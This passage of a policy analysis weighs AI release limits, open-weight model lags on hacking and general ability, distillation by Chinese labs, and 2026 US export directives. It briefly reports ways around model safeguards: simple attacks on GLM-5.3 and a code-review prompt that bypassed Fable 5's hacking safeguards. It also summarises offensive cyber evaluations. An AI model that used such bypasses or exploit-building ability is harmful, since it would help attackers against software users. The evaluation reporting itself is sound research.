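A release limit gives defenders useful time only if it restrains the developer that would otherwise have published first, and if nobody else has stolen the weights or distilled enough of the model's ability to match it. Someone also has to know about the danger and be able to finish useful protective work in the time gained. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubts that the delay is worthwhile. The Patriot Post quotes him as saying in August that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk. But a month's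 delay helps defenders a lot if they already have a list of flaws to repair, and very little if nobody has started looking.

A limit can influence foreign governments by example or through negotiation, but both are harder than influencing a domestic competitor. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the employers they turned down, and those employers then take more interest in the practice. This works because the companies compete for the same staff, and sometimes for the same customers, so it would probably work much less well between Anthropic and Moonshot.

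Governments need other reasons to follow. Beijing would have to see the danger as its own problem, be able to check that American companies were holding back, and value safety more than the customers its developers could win in the meantime. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, report that China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering. Singer thinks this reaction probably reflects geopolitics and may change as Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. But then Beijing would be responding to that evidence, and the American limit might have contributed little.

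Verification is a practical obstacle. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have called for tools that would make deliberate pacing possible, and Singer says the science of checking commitments to such pacing is still young. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, which would keep an agreement possible even if neither side wants one yet. Before the September round of that dialogue, the Center for American Progress argued that the two countries should explicitly discuss slowing down.

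The claim about bargaining power depends more on chips than on release limits. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage in computing power. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly presents a longer American lead as a source of time and leverage.

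For this to work, leading models must continue to need more chips than China can make, smuggle or rent abroad. The controls also mustn't speed up Chinese alternatives so much that they become self-defeating. The standard objection to strict controls, according to CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, is that they encourage competing technologies that may end up better than American ones. Finally, Beijing must want relief from the controls, or fear falling behind, enough to accept restrictions on its own developers.

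A government can offer to relax chip controls in return for Chinese restraint, or keep them to protect a lead that lets its own companies slow down, but it can't do both. Amodei's plan relies on keeping them, which gives China less to gain from an agreement. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy in December 2026 as facing a similar choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls.

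Chip controls may also make it harder to influence Beijing by example. Stan cites the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who objected that Amodei calls for measures to slow China down while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, added that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Slowing China down and seeking its cooperation are compatible, since rivals can bargain while each tries to gain an advantage. But a Chinese official has reason to suspect that a competitor's safety proposal is mainly about competition when it comes with export controls.

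### A published model cannot come back

When it is unclear whether a model is dangerous, a government has reason to wait, because it can later allow the release of a model it wrongly withheld, but nobody can recall published weights. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value".

A simple calculation shows when the argument works. Suppose a country can let a developer publish now, or wait for a test that will show whether the model is dangerous. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous and *H* the harm it would then do. Let *b* be the benefit that people lose during the wait and *B* the benefit that the model would bring afterwards. Publishing now is worth *b* + *B* − *pH*. Waiting, and then publishing only if the model proves safe, is worth (1 − *p*)*B*. Waiting is therefore better by:

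*p*(*H* − *B*) − *b*

If the chance of danger is 10%, the harm is 100, the later benefit is 20 and the loss during the wait is 2, the expected value of waiting is 6 higher than that of releasing immediately.

Now let *q* be the probability that a foreign developer immediately publishes an equivalent model, whatever the country decides. In that case, waiting prevents no harm and deprives nobody of the benefit, but it costs the country business worth *c*. The advantage of waiting becomes:

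(1 − *q*)(*p*(*H* − *B*) − *b*) − *qc*

If *q* is 50%, waiting is still worthwhile in the example if the lost business is worth less than 6. If *q* is 90%, the threshold falls to about 0.7. So irreversibility is a good reason for caution about a capability that nobody else is about to publish, but a weak one when an open rival has almost caught up.

The calculation also assumes that people learn something during the wait. A government that can't say what evidence would change its mind could use the same argument to withhold a model forever. Some dangers may appear only after release, however careful the test. Toner says new techniques could suddenly make models that have already spread much better at hacking. That possibility makes publishing weights riskier than tests suggest, and a longer wait might not reveal the problem.

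Irreversibility is a weaker argument against offering a model through an API, because the developer can withdraw access. But the developer can't take back the vulnerabilities customers have already found with the model, or the outputs a rival has already used for training.

### Who pays for restraint

A country that restrains its own developers bears most of the cost, while everyone gains from the delay. Suppose a release limit prevents $10 billion of damage worldwide and costs American companies $3 billion. If a fifth of the damage would have occurred in the United States, the country loses $1 billion overall, although the world gains $7 billion. So each government has a reason to wait for another to act first. Companies face the same problem, and Leicht thinks a slowdown would remove little of the risk if even one major developer refused to join.

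Defenders of limits can reply that the country's share of the benefit may be larger than this. If two-fifths of the damage fell in the United States, the same limit would save the country $1 billion on balance. Staged access raises that share, because the government can make sure American hospitals, banks and power companies are among the first to repair their systems. These repairs protect them whether attackers use foreign or American models.

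If all the leading American developers slow down together, none of them loses customers to the others, which is why Amodei wants industry-wide rules. Customers could still leave for Chinese models, so he would also limit the slowdown to the length of the American lead.

The Patriot Post objects that the United States would still have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. A country can reduce that risk by setting a short limit and renewing it only while it seems to be working. If a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model in the meantime, the government can lift the limit, and domestic developers will have lost some weeks of sales. Lifland would likewise abandon his proposed pause on development if negotiations failed. But a pause that everyone expects to end soon puts less pressure on Beijing to respond and gives Chinese developers a reason to wait it out.

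## How far behind open-weight models are, and how much delay a limit adds

Most measurements from 2026 put the best open-weight models between two and seven months behind the best closed ones. Much of that lag would exist without any release limit, because foreign developers need time to catch up. The value of a limit therefore depends on how much time it adds to the lag.

### Government tests of hacking ability

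The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It matched each one with the closed model that performed about as well, and took the time between their release dates as the gap.

Part of the testing used 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. Eighteen require only a general technical background, and eight require ten or more years' experience in cybersecurity. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in each attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

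AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks, and because a model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for one step or may be bad at long plans. Together, the two tests give a gap of 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

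The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result on hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) placed the model level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on cyber tasks. On overall ability, which also covers software engineering, science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. CAISI combines scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that were not all given the same tests.

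Later in July the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, just before the company was due to publish the weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best American models achieved this on 20 of the 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so on none. It still scored 32% overall because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps such as making V8 crash.

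Averages can be misleading because an attacker may need to succeed only once. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If each run had an independent 10% chance of success, ten runs would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But the 10% figure is uncertain because it rests on a single success. The simulated network also has no defenders, whereas a real company might notice the failed attempts.

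GLM-5.3 soon narrowed the gap in exploit building. In September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues) reported that the model can build complete exploits on its own, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview on 7 April. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, after further safety work. On that schedule, the lag for this capability was a little under five months.

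Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But Lambert (2026), who thinks warnings about open-weight models have been exaggerated, also concluded in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos.

### Measurements of general ability

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier estimate of three months, from October 2025. The group found a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

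Epoch AI also has a version of the index for hacking, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit construction. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses it to compare GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may mean little.

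Another approach compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months, so this lag means closed models can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can. Open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, so on these data the gap was closing. The Decoder reports that a Lyptus Research study applied the same approach to 291 hacking tasks and found a lag of 5.7 months.

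Raschka measures how far behind open-weight models are by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when someone published weights that matched it. By this measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

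These figures rise and fall without a clear trend. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain this as a cycle in which a leading company finds a new way to improve models and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and catch up. They divide the history into three periods, early scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that open models took half as long to catch up in each period as in the one before. Three periods are weak evidence that this trend will continue.

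| Source | What it measures | Open-weight model | Lag | Count ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | At release |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | At release |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | At release |
| Epoch AI | Overall ability | Best available | 4 months | Average, January to May 2026 |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
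| Raschka | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | At release |
| Raschka | Overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 3 December 2026 |

### Why the figures differ

Open-weight models are further behind in some skills than in others, but evaluators disagree on which. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on hacking than on overall ability, whereas Epoch AI found a longer lag on hacking. One reason may be Mythos Preview, which Epoch estimates was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit building. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, and AISI warned that this result could not be used to predict how quickly open models would match the jump itself. AISI also says its tests don't support conclusions about other capabilities, so they can't be used to estimate how long a dangerous ability in biology would take to spread.

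Estimates of the lag differ partly because they count to different dates. The lag drops when a leading open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 64 to 93 days behind in a month without changing. Barry counts to mid-October, when GLM-5.3 was two months old. GLM-5.3 scores between GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, and GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. If the count stops on 28 August, when the weights were due, the lag is between four and six months, similar to AISI's estimate.

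A government worried about a fixed capability usually has more time than the lag at release suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from 64 days before its release. The release also made every lower level of capability openly available, including Ergo's, which had taken 148 days to spread.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, CAISI reported scores of 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8. On a well-known public test of science questions, both scored about 91%. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, and once every good model scores above 90%, the test can't show much of a gap.

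Results also depend on elicitation, the effort that testers put into getting the best performance from a model. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers allowed it ten million tokens instead of two million. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

Comparing models at equal token limits also leaves out price. AISI calculated that a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, though extra attempts may not make up for a skill the weaker model lacks.

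For a criminal, the practical gap may be smaller than any of these figures. In the Kimi K3 test, the two institutes measured the American models' full ability by switching off their system-level safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but the same attacks failed against Claude. A criminal who cannot get past Claude's safeguards may therefore gain more from GLM-5.3 than from a stronger closed model.

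Unreleased models bias the figures in the other direction. All of these measurements start when a closed model is announced or released to customers, but the developer had it earlier. If a company uses a model internally for two months before release, an open equivalent that appears three months after release is five months behind. Google, for example, gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, two weeks before its public release, and must have had it for some time before that. Open-weight developers also hold models before publishing them, but only the closed developer's hold makes the true lag longer than the measured one.

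### How followers learn from the leader

An American release limit can slow foreign developers only because they learn from the leading companies. They do so in several ways, and a limit interferes with only some of these.

Distillation requires access to the leading model or its outputs. Training on a stronger model's answers takes much less compute than finding good answers by trial and error, especially for long tasks such as fixing a large program, where a worked example shows each step. A company that keeps its model private prevents others from distilling it, unless selected users pass on its outputs.

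Laboratories that are behind can learn from a paper or a talk which training technique worked, without any access to the model. Laboratories also work backwards from a rival's finished product, as Cloutier and colleagues describe. A limit on releasing models doesn't stop a company from publishing research, but it does make reverse engineering harder, because outsiders have less to examine.

Knowing that something is possible can save developers years of hesitation. After OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, other laboratories knew that training a model to reason at length before answering improved its results. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later. A developer that withholds a model but announces what it can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, still shows competitors what is possible. Keeping those capabilities secret would avoid this, but it would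 also leave defenders without a warning.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets its full capability at once. If the thief publishes them, the lag ends that day, however long open-weight developers would have taken to catch up. A release limit does not protect against theft, and a longer hold leaves more time for a theft before the public release.

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), by tilmanr and Schaeffer, divides Chinese AI capabilities into homegrown ones and those derived from the United States. The homegrown ones depend on China's own chips, talent and data. The derived ones come from sources such as smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage and the use of American models to do research. The authors want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which today's lag does not show. They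 single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and is easier to fix than most of the other sources.

### Distillation and the defences against it

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they write that the companies took billions of tokens from these models and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. They say it made development significantly faster and cheaper, but do not estimate how many months it saved.

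Two of the allegations concern models in the lag measurements. The agencies repeat the White House's charge that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, and add that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it would have had at most 37 days to collect and use the data, which would fit the last stages of training better than the long first stage. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation at the end of September.

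The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. The mistake may be only in the dates, and the agencies presumably have evidence they cannot publish, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on the details of their account.

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives a breakdown by company of the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic had reported: about 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic has since attributed another 28.8 million to operators affiliated with Alibaba. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. This suggests that the companies particularly value the newest model, which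 a release limit would withhold.

Distillation is hard to detect because each account's traffic can look ordinary. The Alibaba operators reportedly used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. From the same figures, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might send. The agencies also describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that hide where requests come from and pass them to American models. If a provider blocks one route, the software automatically switches to another.

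The agencies recommend that American companies watch for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum allowance and for ordinary subscriptions with the traffic of a large business. They also want model developers, cloud providers and resellers to share what they see, because each may notice only a small part of a campaign. They suggest subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that a model trained on them learns less. This could harm customers who are wrongly suspected. It may also fail against the most capable distillers, since the agencies report that some check the quality of the answers to detect such countermeasures.

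Even perfect account monitoring wouldn't prevent all distillation. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, writes that direct attacks may be fairly simple to stop, but that trailing developers can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model. Monitoring wouldn't catch this, because the accounts belong to genuine customers doing genuine work. Withholding the model from the public would remove most of those conversations, so a release limit could block this route.

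### How much a hold adds

A simple calculation shows how access affects the value of a limit. Suppose a foreign developer would publish an equivalent of a new closed model after 6 months if it could use that model throughout. Now suppose the closed developer holds the model back for 3 months and then releases it as usual. Let *s* be the share of the foreign developer's progress that depends on access to the model, so without access it works at 1 − *s* of its normal speed.

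During the hold, the follower completes 3(1 − *s*) months' worth of work. It then has 6 − 3(1 − *s*) = 3 + 3*s* months of work left, which it does at full speed. The open-weight equivalent therefore arrives after:

3 + (3 + 3*s*) = 6 + 3*s* months

If the hold never ended, the follower would need 6/(1 − *s*) months to do all the work without access.

| Share *s* that depends on access | Open weights arrive after a 3-month hold | Added by the 3-month hold | Added by a permanent hold |
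|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.3 | 6.9 months | 0.9 months | 2.6 months |
| 1 | 9 months | 3 months | Unlimited, because the follower never catches up |

Each month a country withholds a model adds *s* months of delay, up to the maximum in the last column. With *s* at 0.3, a country that withheld a model forever would gain less than three months, because the follower would reach the same capability without it. In terms of the earliest-release model, a domestic hold can delay the foreign arrival date, which the futility argument treats as fixed.

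A hold can shorten the published lag even while it delays diffusion. With *s* at 0.3, the open-weight model arrives 6.9 months after the closed developer first had the capability, but only 3.9 months after the public release. Someone using Raschka's method would see the lag fall from 6 months to 3.9 and might conclude that open models were catching up faster. So if the lag shrinks while American companies are holding models back, that is poor evidence that the holds have failed.

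Even when *s* is zero, the hold keeps the closed model itself from the public for three months. This helps little if safeguards stop nearly all misuse of the hosted model, because few attackers would have gained from an earlier release. If customers can get round the safeguards, the hold means attackers go three months without the strongest available tool while selected defenders work with it.

The calculation also assumes that the follower has no close substitute for the withheld model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the two are only three points apart on Epoch's hacking index. If Z.ai did distil GPT-5.5, it lost access to the best model for building exploits but soon had a nearly equivalent one to learn from. Z.ai's rapid progress is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if every leading American company had held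 back.

### What is known about the share that depends on access

There is no good estimate of *s*. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese companies have made real engineering advances, and that benchmark scores can't separate their effect from that of distillation. Counting exchanges doesn't help much either, because a few thousand well-chosen examples may teach a model more than millions of ordinary ones. Anthropic attributes nearly 200 times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to DeepSeek, but Alibaba's models are not correspondingly better.

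Some evidence suggests that access to stronger models matters a lot in the later stages of development. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a finished base model particular skills and behaviour. A stronger model's outputs are especially useful at that stage. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months, so it may have been gaining quickly from outputs that a limit would deny it. But post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, and a developer can do that without help from a rival.

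The value of *s* probably differs between skills. The agencies say that Moonshot distilled skills including software engineering and mathematics, but they don't mention hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index but did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Safeguards on American models may help explain this, since a follower can't train on answers that those models refuse to give. However, Z.ai called GLM-5.3's hacking abilities "emergent" in the title of its announcement, which suggests that they came with better general coding. If so, a follower could learn a dangerous skill from outputs that look harmless.

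The policy-relevant quantity is how much a particular limit would slow the follower, which is less than everything the follower has gained from American models. If a new Claude model were withheld, Moonshot could still distil older ones and keep the data it had already collected. It would also still benefit from smuggled chips and hired staff. The whole American-derived share that tilmanr and Schaeffer describe is therefore an upper bound on *s* for a release limit, and probably a loose one.

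A sudden, effective block on distillation would be the best test, because the lag should then grow. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing both chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. If that happens, it will be hard to tell which was responsible. So far the general lag has not grown. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out less than two months after the agencies' advisory and was closer to the frontier at release than Kimi K3 had been, though Moonshot may have collected its training data before American companies tightened their defences.

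Neither extreme value of *s* fits the evidence well. If *s* were zero, companies would have little reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts, and if it were one, they could not train strong base models of their own. A value between 0.1 and 0.5 seems plausible, though this is a judgement, not a measurement. In that range, a three-month hold by all the leading closed developers would delay open-weight equivalents by about nine days to six weeks.

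## What American restrictions did in 2026

For 18 days in June 2026, the American government restricted access to Anthropic's two most capable models. A few weeks later, officials began to discuss restricting Chinese models inside the United States. The June order tests what a sudden limit on one American developer can achieve, and the later debate raises the question of how far Washington can control the use of weights a foreign company has already published.

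### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

President Trump's executive order of 2 June invited AI companies to work voluntarily with the government before releasing their most advanced models, including through a 30-day cybersecurity review. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the order disclaimed any licensing of AI developers and set a 1 August deadline for the review's framework.

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on a single company, Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards against its use for hacking. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

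The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal instrument, an "is-informed letter". American export controls usually work through published lists of goods and technologies. An is-informed letter is faster because it tells one company that particular exports need a licence. This one cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

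Mayer Brown found several weak points in this reasoning. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider doesn't hand over the technology or source code. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. The military intelligence regulation covers specific countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could instead publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer.

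The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality at short notice. With a few weeks' warning, it might have set up identity checks. So the worldwide shutdown is better evidence about sudden orders than about limits on foreign access in general.

The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as asking the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method exposed a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. It accepted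 that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process that Congress has set in law.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if its account is right, the order could not have kept this ability from foreigners even briefly, because the order covered only one company and OpenAI went on selling a model with the same ability. Critics of national limits usually attribute such gaps to foreign developers, but this one came from an American competitor.

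On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The order had kept the model from defenders as well as attackers for two weeks, and became something like staged access only with the exemption.

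The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Anthropic said it would restore Fable 5 gradually. It could release Mythos 5 to American organisations, and said it would coordinate with the government on extending access to other partners at home and abroad.

The order may have had a more lasting effect on how American companies release new models. Also on 26 June, another developer announced that it had shown the government its next models and, at the government's request, would release them first to a small group of trusted partners. This was apparently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, since Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration extended its restrictions to that model. The company called the arrangement a short-term step. It was formally voluntary, but the company had good reason to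 agree because a rival had just lost two products overnight.

### What GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show about the order

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the directive, under a licence that allows almost any use. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government released a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

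Graylin and Rosenwasser say that the timing of the three releases was no coincidence. They may be right about the marketing, but training a large model takes more than a day, so Z.ai must have nearly finished GLM-5.2 before the directive. The directive could have affected the release date and slogans at most. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July, almost four weeks after the directive ended.

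These releases do show that customers who lost Fable 5 had alternatives. A company that wanted help with ordinary programming could download GLM-5.2 that weekend and get a better model by the end of July.

Both models trailed the best American ones, so they don't show that an equal substitute was available. On Raschka's index, no open-weight model reached Fable 5's level until November. The order therefore restricted access to the most advanced abilities at a time when people could not yet download a model that had them. Its weakness in June was that other American models were on sale.

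Eighteen days is also too short to test whether a limit slows foreign developers. If between a tenth and a half of their progress depends on access to the leading model, withholding it for 18 days would delay an open-weight equivalent by two to nine days. That delay would be undetectable, because how far leading open models trail the leading model at release has varied by weeks from one to the next. The effect was probably smaller, since developers abroad could still learn from GPT-5.5.

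For the same reason, the release of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 doesn't prove that the order failed. The order was meant to keep foreigners from using two other models, and for two weeks it did so completely, by denying those models to Americans as well. It ended before anyone could learn whether a longer, better-designed limit would have done more good than harm.

### The July proposals and Dean Ball's argument

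Within days of Kimi K3's launch, American officials were discussing how to discourage companies from using it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Axios, lists restrictions on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity among the options. It adds that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on the Entity List, a step it says would effectively block American access to their technology.

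That overstates the effect of the list, which restricts supplies to a company. The worry about Kimi K3 concerned what Americans were getting from a company. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls export controls on imports a "puzzling idea". The American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf had integrated Z.ai's models even though Z.ai was already on the list.

Officials also suggested declaring a national emergency, which would let the president restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models. Milder ideas included warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, compulsory disclosure, and summoning companies before hostile congressional committees. An essay in Lawfare mentions proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table".

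The administration justified these ideas partly by accusing Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which Moonshot denies. Lambert thinks the timeline makes it unlikely that distilling Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3. The June directive strengthens this objection, because Anthropic had Fable 5 switched off for 18 of the 37 days between its release and Kimi K3's launch, and then restored it only gradually. The charge about Fable 5 therefore looks weak, though Moonshot may have distilled other American models.

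Stout reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy who now works for OpenAI, thinks open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model has to charge customers more than the model costs to run, which is hard if customers can get one almost as good from any hosting company. Ball expects a world dominated by open weights to end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

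Stout replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and he wants a healthy mix of open and proprietary models. Investment had not collapsed by 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest cloud companies' spending on AI infrastructure that year at roughly $725 billion, even though Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. But investors are betting on future profits, so the decline that Ball predicts could still happen.

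Even if Ball is right, his argument counts against open weights only for people who want the frontier to advance quickly. Someone who agrees with Amodei that the frontier should slow down might welcome weaker investment. That would be a crude way to slow it, though, because it wouldn't give anyone control over the models that Moonshot or Z.ai had already published.

### Who wanted what

In late July, 179 AI companies signed an open letter urging the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later, and Lawfare lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations as supporters. The letter asked that American developers keep access to open models "already available worldwide", with proportionate safeguards. It did not mention China, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

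Many of these companies make money when others use open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out computers. Nvidia and Meta also publish open-weight models, so they would have reason to fear a precedent against such models in general. SpaceX bought Anysphere, which makes Cursor and built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

Ordinary businesses benefit too. Airbnb uses Qwen to run its AI customer service agent, and DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi. Airbnb says its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on American models and that it uses Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States.

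OpenAI's position is harder to explain by commercial interest alone. It loses customers to cheap Chinese models and employs Ball, yet joined the letter. OpenAI also publishes some open weights, and since it has to ask the government's permission for its own releases, it may not want Washington to gain more powers over models.

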